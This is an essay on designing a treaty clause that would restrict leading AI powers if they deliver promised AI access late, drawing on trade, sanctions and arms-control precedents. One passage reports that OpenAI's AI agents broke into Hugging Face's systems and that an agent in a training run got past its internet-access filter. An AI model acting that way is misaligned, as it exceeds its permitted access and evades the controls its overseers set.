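### Two deadlines that removed a protection

The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Agriculture contained a "peace clause", Article 13, which protected farm subsidies from most legal challenges as long as they stayed within agreed limits. It took effect in 1995 and expired at the end of 2003. The European Union and the United States, which subsidised their farmers heavily, had the most to lose from its expiry.

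The expiry didn't depend on a breach, so nobody had to prove one. It gave the big subsidisers more to lose if the farm trade talks failed, because they needed other members' agreement to extend their protection. The talks in Cancún collapsed in September 2003, and the protection ended on schedule.

The expiry had modest results. Canada and Brazil both started cases against American farm support in 2007, but neither led to a ruling. The best-known case, Brazil's challenge to American cotton subsidies, began in 2002, before the expiry. Brazil won because the subsidies had exceeded the level that the peace clause protected. After the protection ended, subsidies stayed legal until someone challenged them successfully, and few governments had the money and patience to try.

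A rule on deep-sea mining shows a different weakness. The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters and has spent years writing rules for commercial extraction. Under a 1994 agreement, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Authority's Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the application.

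Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, used this rule in 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian mining business. The deadline fell on 9 July 2023. The Council had not finished the rules by then, but it had nothing to approve because the company had not applied. The Council declared that commercial mining should not begin without rules and set itself a new target of 2025, which it also missed. In April 2025 the company's American subsidiary applied for a permit from the United States, which has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and isn't a member of the Authority.

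A very small state had put nearly 170 members under time pressure. But the default required the Council to act, and governments disagreed about whether "consider and provisionally approve" allowed it to refuse, whereas the sanctions on Iran returned without any decision by the Security Council. The seabed default also referred to unfinished rules. A reversed snapback would do the same if its drafters left the limits on incumbents for later.

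### The pattern and its exceptions

The table compares the clauses. "Default" means what happens if no deciding body acts, or if the clause has no deciding body.

| Clause | Trigger | Finder of fact | Clock | Default | Who bears the cost | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1022 | Missed signature, or significant failure afterwards | Secretary-General, High Representative or force commander | 5 days | Sanctions return | Yugoslavia and the Bosnian Serbs | No |
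| US-Korea car clause | Complaint about car trade | Panel drawn by lot | About 6 months | No tariff rise without a panel finding | Either side, but mainly Korea | Apparently not |
| Japan's investment deal | Project not funded | None | At least 45 business days | Japan loses interest; tariffs are optional | Japan | No known case |
| Korea's investment deal | Project not funded | None | 45 days | Korea loses returns; tariffs are optional | Korea | No known case, but tariff threats |
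| Montreal Protocol, Article 5 | Notice that aid is inadequate | Meeting of the parties | Until the next meeting | Temporary protection ends | The developing country | Apparently not |
| JCPOA, paragraphs 26 and 36 | Sanctions return, or a complaint stays unresolved | None | None under 26; normally 35 days under 36 | Iran may stop performing | The other participants | Yes, from 2019 |
| WTO peace clause | A calendar date | None | 9 years | Protection of subsidies ends | Large subsidisers | Yes, at the end of 2003 |
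| Seabed two-year rule | Request by a state | None | 2 years | Council must consider a pending application | States that want rules first | Yes, from 2021 |

The clauses here that are triggered by a stronger party's failure release the weaker side or remove a protection. None automatically places a new restriction on the stronger side. The US-Korea car clause is a partial exception, because Korea could have used it to raise tariffs on American cars. But that would have restored old tariffs, and Korea would have needed a panel's approval.

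Mexico is a better counterexample, since it was the weaker side but placed a new restriction on the United States, which at least partly gave way. A North American Free Trade Agreement panel found that the United States had broken its obligations by refusing to process applications from Mexican trucking companies. The United States still didn't comply, and in March 2009, after Congress had blocked funding for a cross-border programme, Mexico put tariffs on a range of American goods. Grimmett reports that Mexico halved the tariffs in July 2011, when the United States announced a new programme, and suspended the rest that October, after the first Mexican company received permission to operate.

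Brazil came close to doing the same over cotton. In 2009 WTO arbitrators allowed it to retaliate against American trade, under rules that let a winning state do so unless every member agrees to stop it. Before Brazil acted, the United States offered 147 million dollars a year for Brazilian cotton farmers, and in 2014 it paid another 300 million to end the dispute. The United States kept much of its support for cotton. An AI agreement that allowed such payments might satisfy a claimant state that mainly wanted compensation, but an incumbent could pay for more time without accepting any limits.

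Mexico and Brazil each had to win a legal case and then decide to retaliate, so neither case involved a restriction that took effect automatically after a missed deadline. They could retaliate because they controlled access to their own markets, and their own customs officers could collect the tariffs.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a more automatic penalty for its stronger parties. Only industrialised countries had binding emission targets, and the compliance rules set out in advance new restrictions for any that missed its target for 2008 to 2012. The country would have to make up the difference in the next period, plus an extra 30 per cent, and would lose the right to sell emission allowances.

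Canada was far above its target. In December 2011 it announced its withdrawal, which took effect two weeks before the first period ended, so it never faced the penalty. The rules also left it unclear whether the penalty was legally binding, because making it binding required an amendment that the parties never adopted.

Kyoto is therefore the closest precedent for a reversed snapback, and a discouraging one. Its drafters wrote an automatic restriction on the stronger parties, but a government that expected to be restricted could leave. Mexico's tariffs were less automatic but worked better, because the United States couldn't withdraw from them without giving up the trade itself. A claimant state could similarly tax or block an incumbent's products at the border, but it couldn't stop the incumbent from training a model at home.

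## Deciding that promised AI access is late

The Kyoto Protocol penalised countries whose emissions exceeded a numerical target. Access to AI is harder to measure. "Advanced AI by 2029" could mean accounts on a chatbot, a model that a ministry runs on its own computers, or enough computing power to train a new one. Before anyone can penalise an incumbent for being late, the parties have to agree on what it should have provided. A reversed snapback is still hypothetical, so its trigger, clock and default have to be designed, with existing voting rules and disputes as a guide.

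### A promise precise enough to break

An access promise should specify a capability, an amount of computing power, a number of users and a date. The number of users and the date are the easiest to check, because an inspector can count working accounts on a given day.

Capability is harder because a model falls behind as better ones are released. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If incumbents promised a particular model at signing and delivered it two years later, it would by then be about 28 points behind the best one on that trend. Claimant states might not want it even for free, because they could probably download something better. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card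 trail the frontier by a year or less.

A relative promise would avoid this problem. The incumbents could promise a model that scores within seven points of the best one any of them sells, which is half a year's progress at the recent rate. That is close to the gap between the two leading countries. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

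A much narrower margin would be hard to enforce because the scores are estimates, and nobody could reliably say that a model was one point short. The 90 per cent confidence interval is 2.8 points wide for o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, and 4.7 points wide for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025. At 14 points a year, that uncertainty equals between ten weeks and four months of progress.

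An incumbent could also manipulate the score by supplying a version that does well on the tests and poorly at ordinary work. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular tests, which makes the index overestimate some models. For hosted access, meaning use of a model over the internet, a simpler rule might work better. Claimant states would get whatever the incumbent sells to its own business customers, on the same day. Neither rule covers a model that the incumbent keeps for its own researchers.

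Chips age too, so a promise of computing power should specify hours of use on chips below a certain age. If the capacity already exists, an inspector can check on the due date whether claimant states can use it. But a new data centre that is late takes months to finish. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre at 12 months and the fastest completed frontier facility at around four months. A promise to build one would need interim dates for the site, the power supply and the chips, so that claimant states could complain while there was still time to catch up.

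### Complaints, evidence and excuses

The right to complain mattered so much in the disputes over Iran because a valid notification was enough to start the countdown to snapback, whether or not the complaint was true. If independent assessors check the facts, the parties can let more states complain. Any claimant state could give notice, including on behalf of another that feared offending an incumbent. Incumbents should not be able to give notice, because they would use the clause against each other.

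The assessors would have the fairly narrow job of establishing whether the promised access had arrived. Finke considers the much harder question of when states could safely relax limits on AI, and finds that the conditions that best capture the danger tend to be difficult to verify. A fixed date is easy to verify but indicates little about danger. That weakness hardly matters for an access promise, since the assessors don't have to judge danger.

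Excuses for missing a deadline would cause more trouble. An incumbent might close the promised model to outside users after discovering that someone had tried to steal it. That may be a sensible precaution, but the incumbent holds most of the evidence. Finke warns that if limits could be relaxed only in the absence of AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. An incumbent that wanted more time would be similarly tempted, and exaggerating an ordinary fault would be easier than causing an incident.

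Vague excuses can lead to lasting disputes. Several arms treaties, for example, let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea used such a clause to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still don't recognise its departure. An AI agreement would do better with a short, closed list of excuses for late access and a time limit for each.

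Checking whether the incumbent still sells the same model to its own customers would expose many false claims of a security incident. If it does, the danger is probably not serious enough to justify withholding the model from claimant states, unless the breach was on the claimant state's side, such as stolen passwords. The list of valid excuses for delay should also cover a claimant state that isn't ready to receive what it was promised. New export controls shouldn't count, because the government that made the promise also writes the controls.

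### The arithmetic in the Security Council

Suppose the parties copied Resolution 2231 and gave the decision to the UN Security Council. The incumbents would start out exempt from the limits, but the exemption would end 30 days after a notice that access was late unless the Council voted to continue it. Continuing it would take nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.

The United States and China would presumably both vote for their own exemption. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from certain votes on peaceful settlement, and Resolution 2231 relied on the Council's sanctions power. The two countries would then need seven more votes from the other thirteen members. The claimant states would need seven of those thirteen to vote no or abstain.

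This would favor the incumbents, although it looks balanced. If France, Russia and the United Kingdom supported the exemption, the incumbents would need only four of the ten elected members, while the claimant states would need seven. Even the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, would fall short of seven in a typical year. Sievers and Daws counted six of its members on the Council in 2021 and five in 2022.

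| Who withholds support | Votes for the exemption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six elected members | 9 | Exemption continues |
| Seven elected members | 8 | Limits begin |
| Russia alone, by veto | 14 | Limits begin |
| China alone, by veto, in a vote on the United States only | 14 | Limits begin |

Claimant states could also win with a single veto, but a permanent member would have to cast it for them. Russia might do so because it would like American and Chinese developers restricted, whatever the merits of the complaint. A claimant state without a permanent member's support would fail even if it had a strong case.

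The parties would also have to choose between one exemption for all incumbents and a separate one for each. With separate exemptions, whenever the United States was late, even trivially, China could use its veto to end the American exemption while keeping its own, and the United States could do the same to China. With a joint exemption, a Chinese veto would restrict China too, so China would have less reason to use it. But an incumbent that had delivered everything on time would be punished for the other's delay.

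Permanent members could also obstruct the process at the start by using what the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2020) describes as the "double veto". When the Council disagrees about whether a question is procedural, a permanent member can veto treating it as procedural and then veto the proposal itself. An incumbent could try this if claimant states asked the Council to confirm that their notice was valid, so the text would have to treat a notice as valid without such a vote.

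Ending the limits would be difficult too. Galbraith's *Ending Security Council Resolutions* points out that the veto makes it hard for the Council to correct decisions as well as make them. If lifting the limits required a new resolution, Russia could veto it and keep the limits on an American developer long after the promised access had arrived.

### Bolton's warning

In *The Iran deal’s dangerous precedent*, a newspaper article from August 2015, John Bolton warned that the Iranian clause could one day "defeat the veto power" of all five permanent members, "especially the United States". Bolton, who had been the American ambassador to the UN under George W. Bush, regarded the veto as his country's only permanent protection there. He thought President Obama had endangered it for a short-term advantage over Russia and China.

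Bolton compared the clause with an American plan from the Korean War. Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, gave the UN General Assembly a larger role to get around Soviet vetoes, although British officials feared that this might backfire. Bolton argued that the United States escaped the consequences only because the Assembly had grown so large and indecisive.

Sievers and Daws replied the next day that Resolution 2231 was substantive, so any permanent member could have vetoed it under Article 27(3) of the Charter. The same, they said, would almost certainly be true of any similar clause in future. They also considered the less likely case of a clause in a procedural resolution, which nobody could veto. The Council couldn't carry out such a resolution if it reduced the veto power, because that would amend the Charter. Under Article 108, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the General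 Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council. They concluded that the precedent had not weakened the veto.

They are right about how such a clause is created, and National Review (2020) relied on the same point when Bolton repeated his warning five years later. A reversed snapback would also need American and Chinese consent.

Bolton is right about what can happen after a state consents. Russia voted for Resolution 2231 in 2015 and could not veto the snapback in 2025. An American president who accepted a reversed snapback would likewise bind a successor who might regret it. The legal reply doesn't remove this risk, since it concerns only the moment of consent. It also doesn't address political pressure, which could grow once governments had a working example to copy.

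Other reactions to the precedent depended on whom the writer expected it to benefit. In *Bolt to the Future*, Tucker (2015) replied to Bolton that many people in developing countries would celebrate the precedent, because they thought the American veto had long protected policies made in Washington. A commentary from the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, calls the clause one of the resolution's "crown jewels" because it overcame Russian and Chinese vetoes. A reverse veto is attractive to states that expect to be accusers, so it would appeal less to the United States and China, which would expect to be accused under an AI agreement.

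Bolton also complained that the participants could extend the time limits by consensus, which he thought would trap complaints in endless talks. The E3's complaint of January 2020 stayed open for more than five years, although they had agreed to the extension. The danger would be greater for a claimant state, which might well keep agreeing to extensions because the country requesting them controls its access. The agreement should cap extensions even when both sides consent.

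### A conference of the parties

Outside the UN, the parties could give the decision to a conference in which every state has one vote and none has a veto. The conference's voting rule would determine how many votes are needed to end the incumbents' exemption.

WTO members let a real exemption lapse in this way. From 1998 they agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads and streaming, but renewal required consensus. At a conference in Cameroon in March 2026, Brazil and Turkey blocked an extension to the end of 2030 that the other 164 members accepted, according to USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) puts more of the blame on Washington for refusing a renewal of about two years that Brazil was willing to accept. On either account, two countries could end an arrangement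 that the United States badly wanted to keep.

The United States soon recovered much of what it had lost. It already had promises from dozens of countries not to tax American digital transmissions, and by May, 60 of the WTO's 166 members had agreed to a permanent ban on such duties among themselves, as Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports. The lapse allowed other countries to charge duties but did not require them to. Incumbents could try something similar with AI by offering separate deals to the states most likely to object.

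Requiring consensus to continue the exemption would also give one state too much power. A single claimant state could trigger the limits on every incumbent over a minor grievance or on behalf of a rival power. A two-thirds vote would be more reasonable. In an agreement with 60 parties, 40 votes would continue the exemption, and 21 parties could end it by withholding their votes.

States that had already received their access might be quick to forgive a delay that affected others. To prevent this, the clause could require the two-thirds to include a majority of the states still waiting. An incumbent could still win that majority by offering some of those states more than it owed them, which could leave the rest with nothing.

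### Rulings that stand unless everyone objects

A technical body could find the facts better than a conference could, but its findings would need legal force. The WTO gives its rulings force through negative consensus, which means that members adopt a report by a panel of trade experts unless they all agree to reject it. The winning country would have to vote against its own victory, so in practice nobody can stop a report at that stage.

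The weakness of negative consensus is that a party can appeal first. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) explains that negative consensus applies unless a party has already appealed. Appeals went to the seven-seat Appellate Body, and filling a seat takes an ordinary consensus of the members. The United States blocked new appointments, and all seven seats are now empty. In EEAS's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), the European Union says that the WTO has no longer guaranteed a binding two-stage process since 11 December 2019.

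A country that loses a case can therefore appeal to a body with no judges, and the ruling against it never takes effect. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". Mail & Guardian cites a WTO official who counts 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year. The United States filed one in February 2026 over a ruling on its own tax credits, on the same day it blocked appointments to the body for the 95th time (Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

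The American government says it has reasons beyond avoiding rulings. It accuses the Appellate Body of inventing rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and says it identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The other members can't outvote it. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026, 132 of them proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the Appellate Body's seats, and the United States refused again. Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but that helps only when both sides of a dispute have joined.

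The WTO's drafters prevented members from vetoing rulings but let them veto the appointment of judges. Russia and China used the same weakness against the committee on Iran. A technical body for AI access should therefore have members from the first day, who stay until they are replaced. The secretariat could draw assessors for each case by lot. If the assessors failed to report in time, the notice would stand, so a leading AI power would gain nothing from disabling the body. An appeal could correct a mistake later, but it shouldn't suspend the result.

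Finke also thinks governments may resent expert councils because they let outsiders decide questions of national importance. That objection is strongest when the experts judge how dangerous AI is. Counting working accounts is much less sensitive, although the count could lead to severe limits on a powerful country's companies. Letting a conference postpone the limits by a large majority would give governments some political control without giving any one of them a veto.

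### A clock for a fast technology

The leading AI model could easily change during the 65 days that the Iranian procedure would normally take. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports Epoch AI's July 2026 analysis.

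This comparison makes a 65-day delay look worse than it is. A new leader may be only slightly better than the last, and The Decoder notes that the steps between leaders have become smaller and more frequent. At 14 points a year, the best score rises by about 2.5 points in 65 days. A claimant state that received access two months late would still get something useful, provided the promise was for the best model at the time of delivery.

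The greater harm comes from a slow procedure that an incumbent can use repeatedly. WTO cases can be even slower. On 25 September 2026, Brazil held consultations with the United States over new American tariffs. Sixty days later, the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel, so the case still had no panel.

If limits began a week after a missed date, an incumbent could face them over a fault that its engineers would soon have fixed, so it would probably refuse to sign. About a month between notice and limits seems a fair compromise, because hosted access is easy to check and usually quick to restore.

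The whole procedure also has to finish within the notice period for withdrawing from the agreement. Otherwise, an incumbent could announce its withdrawal on the day it missed its deadline and leave before the limits began. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement that limits AI, which is shorter than in most of the treaties he uses for comparison.

### A sample clause and how it would run

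The following wording is invented, and the quantities are only illustrative. "The annex" stands for restrictions that the parties would have written in advance.

1. From 1 March 2029, each incumbent shall give each claimant state 50,000 working accounts on a model within seven index points of the best model that any incumbent sells. It shall also provide one million hours of computing a month on AI chips less than two years old.
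2. Access is late if any part of it is missing for seven days in a row.
3. Any claimant state may then notify the secretariat, which shall draw three assessors by lot from the standing list within two days.
4. The assessors shall report within 14 days of the notice. If they do not, the notice stands, unless a claimant state obstructed them.
5. The assessors may pause the clock once, for up to 14 days, because of a security incident that has also led the incumbent to suspend the service for its own customers. They may also pause it for as long as the claimant state is not ready to receive the access.
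6. Thirty days after the notice, plus any pause, the limits in the annex apply to the late incumbent unless the assessors have rejected the notice or full access has arrived. The conference may postpone the limits once, for up to 60 days, by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the states still awaiting access.
7. The limits end when the assessors confirm that full access has worked for 14 days.
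8. An incumbent that withdraws remains bound by this clause for every access date already set.

Suppose that 60 states have joined and that one incumbent delivers only part of what it owes:

| Date in 2029 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Access falls due. The incumbent opens 12,000 of the 50,000 accounts. |
| 8 March | The shortfall has lasted seven days, and a claimant state gives notice. |
| 10 March | The secretariat draws three assessors by lot. |
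| 15 March | The incumbent reports an attempt to steal the model and suspends the service for its own customers too. |
| 22 March | The assessors confirm that 38,000 accounts were missing before the incident. They pause the clock for 14 days. |
| 3 April | The conference votes on a postponement. Only 34 states support it, six fewer than necessary. |
| 21 April | The limits begin. |
| 28 April | The incumbent opens all the accounts. |
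| 12 May | The assessors confirm that access has worked for 14 days, and the limits end. |

The limits begin 51 days after the missed date, or 37 if there is no security incident. The longest postponement would extend the 51 days to 111. No permanent member of the Security Council has a veto at any stage. The incumbent can end the limits by delivering what it promised.

The wording still leaves a loophole. An incumbent could provide full access until 12 May, cut it back in June and face no new limits for at least another 37 days. It could do this several times a year. The parties could close the loophole by restoring the limits after seven days if the same incumbent fell short again within a year. But complicated services sometimes break down by accident, so the assessors would also need the power to ignore a small or brief failure.

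## Which restrictions would fall on the leading developers, and who would apply them

The sample clause leaves the limits on an incumbent that misses its deadline to an annex. The parties could borrow much of that annex from published proposals for AI agreements. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that fears AI much smarter than humans would cause human extinction.

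The writers of these proposals had other purposes, and their work is not evidence that anyone has proposed a reversed snapback. Applying their limits to an incumbent that misses an access date is construction, and so is this menu:

| Restriction | What someone must measure | Earliest start | Main way round it | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training computation | Operations in each training run | At once, if monitors already know where the chips are | Better algorithms, hidden chips | Yes, but not the lost time |
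| Halt to new large runs | Whether big clusters are training | Within days | Starting a run early | Yes, from a saved copy |
| Limit on deployment | Whether customers can use the model | Within hours | Using the model internally | Yes, unless customers have left |
| Limit on chip supply | Shipments of chips and machines | Weeks, with effects over years | Stockpiles, smuggling | Slowly |
| Inspection duties | Inspectors' access to declared sites | Months | Undeclared sites | Inspectors can leave, but they remember what they saw |

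### Caps on training computation

Researchers measure the computation in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps chips perform. The MIRI draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow.

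Scholefield and colleagues list other treaty proposals that would start regulating training at levels from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop an incumbent's companies from training successors to their best models by current methods, but it might have little effect on a country without large developers.

A cap on new training runs alone would let a company keep improving a model it already had. The MIRI draft therefore bans further training above 10²³ FLOP on any model that predates the agreement.

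On MIRI's figures, a data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, while one with 16 would need two years. Inspectors who visited only occasionally would therefore miss most violations at the largest sites, so monitoring there would have to be continuous.

That speed also makes the 30 days between a notice and the start of the limits a problem in a reversed snapback. In that time, the same 100,000 chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 250 times the banned amount, so an incumbent that expected to lose could train its next model before the limits began. The annex could discourage this by counting all computation from the day of the notice and barring the company, while the limits lasted, from using or selling any model trained with more computation than they allow.

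Nobody can enforce a cap without knowing where the chips are. The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. This seems optimistic, because under the draft's own estimates governments would find clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of 100 by about the hundredth, but the smallest only in the second year. Even 120 days is four times as long as the 30 days in the sample clause, so the incumbents would have to register their chips when they signed, long before anyone knew whether access would be late.

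Better algorithms would weaken the cap even if every company obeyed it. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year, according to an estimate cited in the MIRI draft. After two years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what takes nine times as much computation today. Finke therefore doesn't expect a cap on computation to stop progress. MIRI would also ban research into more efficient training, but such a ban is a poor temporary penalty because it is hard to police and would break up research teams that a company couldn't quickly rebuild once the access arrived.

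The cap itself is easy to lift, since the chips and data centres would still be there.

### A halt to new large runs

Monitoring a halt is simpler than monitoring a cap because monitors only need to know whether large clusters are training, not how much computation each run has used. Training currently requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. The MIRI draft suggests that slower cables could limit a cluster to running finished models. It also proposes installing cameras, measuring power use, and rerunning some of the declared work to check that the operator reported it truthfully.

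If monitors still can't tell what a cluster is doing, the draft requires its owner to switch it off. This strong default would give incumbents a reason to make their data centres easy to monitor. In a dispute over late access, a shutdown could also cut off ordinary customers, including those in claimant states, so the parties might want to reserve it for clusters whose owners had refused monitors.

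OpenAI showed in 2026 that a company can stop large training runs quickly. In July its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent in a training run got past the filter on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

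These pauses are good evidence that the engineering is manageable, but weak evidence that a company would obey an order to stop, because OpenAI itself chose what to pause and decided when it was safe to continue. A company that had just lost a dispute over access would have much less reason to cooperate.

The simplest way to evade a halt on new training runs is to start a run the day before the halt takes effect. The halt could also cover unfinished runs without losing the work already done, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training. They could stop at the next saved copy and resume from it later.

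### Limits on deployment and chip supply

A deployment limit would bar companies in a leading power that missed its deadline from selling a model, or from selling it to new customers. Anyone with an account can check whether a service is still running, so checking compliance would not require inspectors in data centres. But a company could keep using the model for its own research, which might matter more than sales if the model helped build the next one.

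If such a limit forced a company to close its best model to everyone, claimant states would lose whatever access they had already received, so the annex would need an exception for the promised accounts. A deployment limit can also do little about downloadable models, because nobody can recall copies that users have already downloaded.

Export limits have a similar problem, because barring an incumbent from exporting AI chips would punish the countries waiting for them. Restricting what the incumbent can buy would make more sense. In a post on how to deal with countries that stay outside an AI agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that the chip supply depends on very few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two of the three main suppliers of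 fast memory are Korean. If those three governments supported the clause, they could hold back deliveries to an incumbent that missed its deadline.

Cutting off chip supplies would work slowly, because the incumbent's existing chips would keep running for years. Smuggling would also weaken the restriction. The MIRI draft estimates that between 100,000 and a million H100s have already reached China illegally. American companies design most of the chips that TSMC makes, so Taiwan would damage its own main industry by withholding them. A threat to cut supplies would be better suited to an incumbent that had ignored the other limits for a year than to one that was a month late with some accounts.

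### Inspections

The claimant states would probably already have inspectors in their data centres to check that they are keeping to their limits, so extending the same inspections to the incumbents looks like the easiest restriction to justify. The MIRI draft describes what an inspection regime could include: a register of chips that governments update at least every 90 days, 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips, and access to suspicious sites within 24 hours.

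Inspections work badly as a penalty for missing a deadline. Inspectors need months to install equipment and learn what normal activity looks like, and an incumbent could use that time to hide things. Every other limit on training would depend on the inspectors' work. The incumbents should therefore accept inspections from the start, and only the other restrictions should begin after a missed deadline.

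Incumbents would object that inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets. The draft tries to limit this risk by forbidding inspectors to take data or storage devices from a training site, and by letting a country approve the members of a team that inspects a suspicious site. The country would have to choose from a list agreed in advance. Otherwise, an incumbent that had missed its deadline could delay an inspection by rejecting one inspector after another.

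Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who expect that national AI safety institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries. The American and Chinese institutes would then each be checking their own country's companies. Claimant states would have to trust those results or set up shared institutes of their own, which would need experts that few of them have.

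### The incumbent's own law

A treaty binds governments, and a company normally has to stop training only if its own country's law requires it. In 1998, Congress passed a law applying the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies. An AI agreement could require each incumbent to pass a similar law at signing. Under that law, the limits would begin when the secretariat certified that access was late, without a further decision by the president.

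This is the only route that restricts training directly, and the incumbent controls it. A government could decline to enforce its law or ask for its repeal. In the United States, a later act of Congress also overrides an earlier treaty in domestic courts. China's government could probably stop a company faster than the American one could, but foreigners would find it harder to confirm that it had done so.

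An international council could press a reluctant government, depending on who sat on it. In the MIRI draft, the council at first consists of the United States and China, which must agree on every new measure and can each veto the technical staff's decisions. That suits an agreement in which the two powers restrain each other and everyone else, but it would make a reversed snapback useless, because a power that missed its deadline could block its own punishment.

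*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, proposes a council that would suit claimant states better. Its 15 members would be the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and no country would have a veto. With every member present, eight members could vote to restrict an incumbent that missed its deadline, even if the United States and China both objected.

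The two drafts also use different defaults for approving medium-sized training runs. In the website's version, a run may go ahead if the international agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend that period. In the MIRI paper, a run can't begin until inspectors from both the United States and China approve it in writing. A reversed snapback could switch a late incumbent's companies from the lenient rule to the strict one, so the parties wouldn't need to invent a new system of control. The inspectors would have to come from other countries, because otherwise the incumbent would be approving its own runs.

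In theory, the chips themselves could apply the default. The MIRI draft mentions hardware locks that would stop new chips from working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. If claimant states held some of the keys, a late incumbent's chips would stop unless those states renewed the licences. Such locks aren't ready, and the draft cites an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. Finke assumes that countries would have no reliable means of halting each other's development. Few incumbents would accept locks that let a foreign government shut down their hospitals' or banks' computing over a dispute about accounts.

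MIRI's draft also allows force, including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, when other measures fail to stop a country from developing superintelligence. Delivering accounts late wouldn't meet that condition, and claimant states would be reckless to act as if it did.

### The market abroad

Claimant states can close their markets to an incumbent's companies without the incumbent's consent, just as Mexico didn't need American consent for its tariffs. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests import bans on AI services from countries outside its proposed agreement. A reversed snapback could apply the same kind of ban to an incumbent that is party to an agreement.

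The European Union already has a system for restricting foreign AI models. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and puts extra duties on its provider. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules in several ways:

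- It can demand documents and information from the provider.
- It can test the model itself, if necessary with access to the source code.
- It can ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw it from the market.
- It can fine a provider that doesn't cooperate up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could face a fine of 600 million euros. The European Commission can impose it without the consent of the American or Chinese government, which makes the Commission a useful model for claimant states.

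But the Commission couldn't lawfully use these powers to punish a missed access date. The act ties them to the provider's duties under European law and to the risks of its models. An incumbent that failed to open accounts in Kenya would breach none of those duties, and it could ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul any restriction imposed as punishment. The EU would need a new law that named late access as a ground for restrictions, probably under its powers over trade. Other states would need similar laws, and WTO members would have to consider whether an import ban broke their WTO commitments. If the incumbents accepted the bans in the agreement, they would find it harder to object to them later.

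The act also doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. The Commission can keep a model out of Europe, but it can't order a company in California to stop training the next one. A company facing a market ban could keep training if it were willing to lose European sales.

The procedure is also too slow for a reversed snapback. The Commission may hold talks with a provider before it requests measures, and it must hear the provider before fining it. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Claimant states could write a faster rule, because their authorities would only have to confirm that the assessors had found access late.

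The best design would probably use both routes. The incumbent's own law would impose the halt on training, and if the government didn't enforce it within a fixed time, the other parties would close their markets. The market restrictions would then depend only on whether the incumbent had applied its own law, which the other parties could observe.

### Is it a safety measure or a penalty?

The main objection to all these limits is that they depend on whether a government delivers the access it promised, not on whether the training is dangerous. If an incumbent's training runs are dangerous, the limits should apply immediately, whether or not 50,000 accounts open on time in another country. Opening the accounts wouldn't make the runs any safer. If the runs aren't dangerous, stopping them is only a penalty, and it deprives many people of better medicine or cheaper services because a government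 broke a promise.

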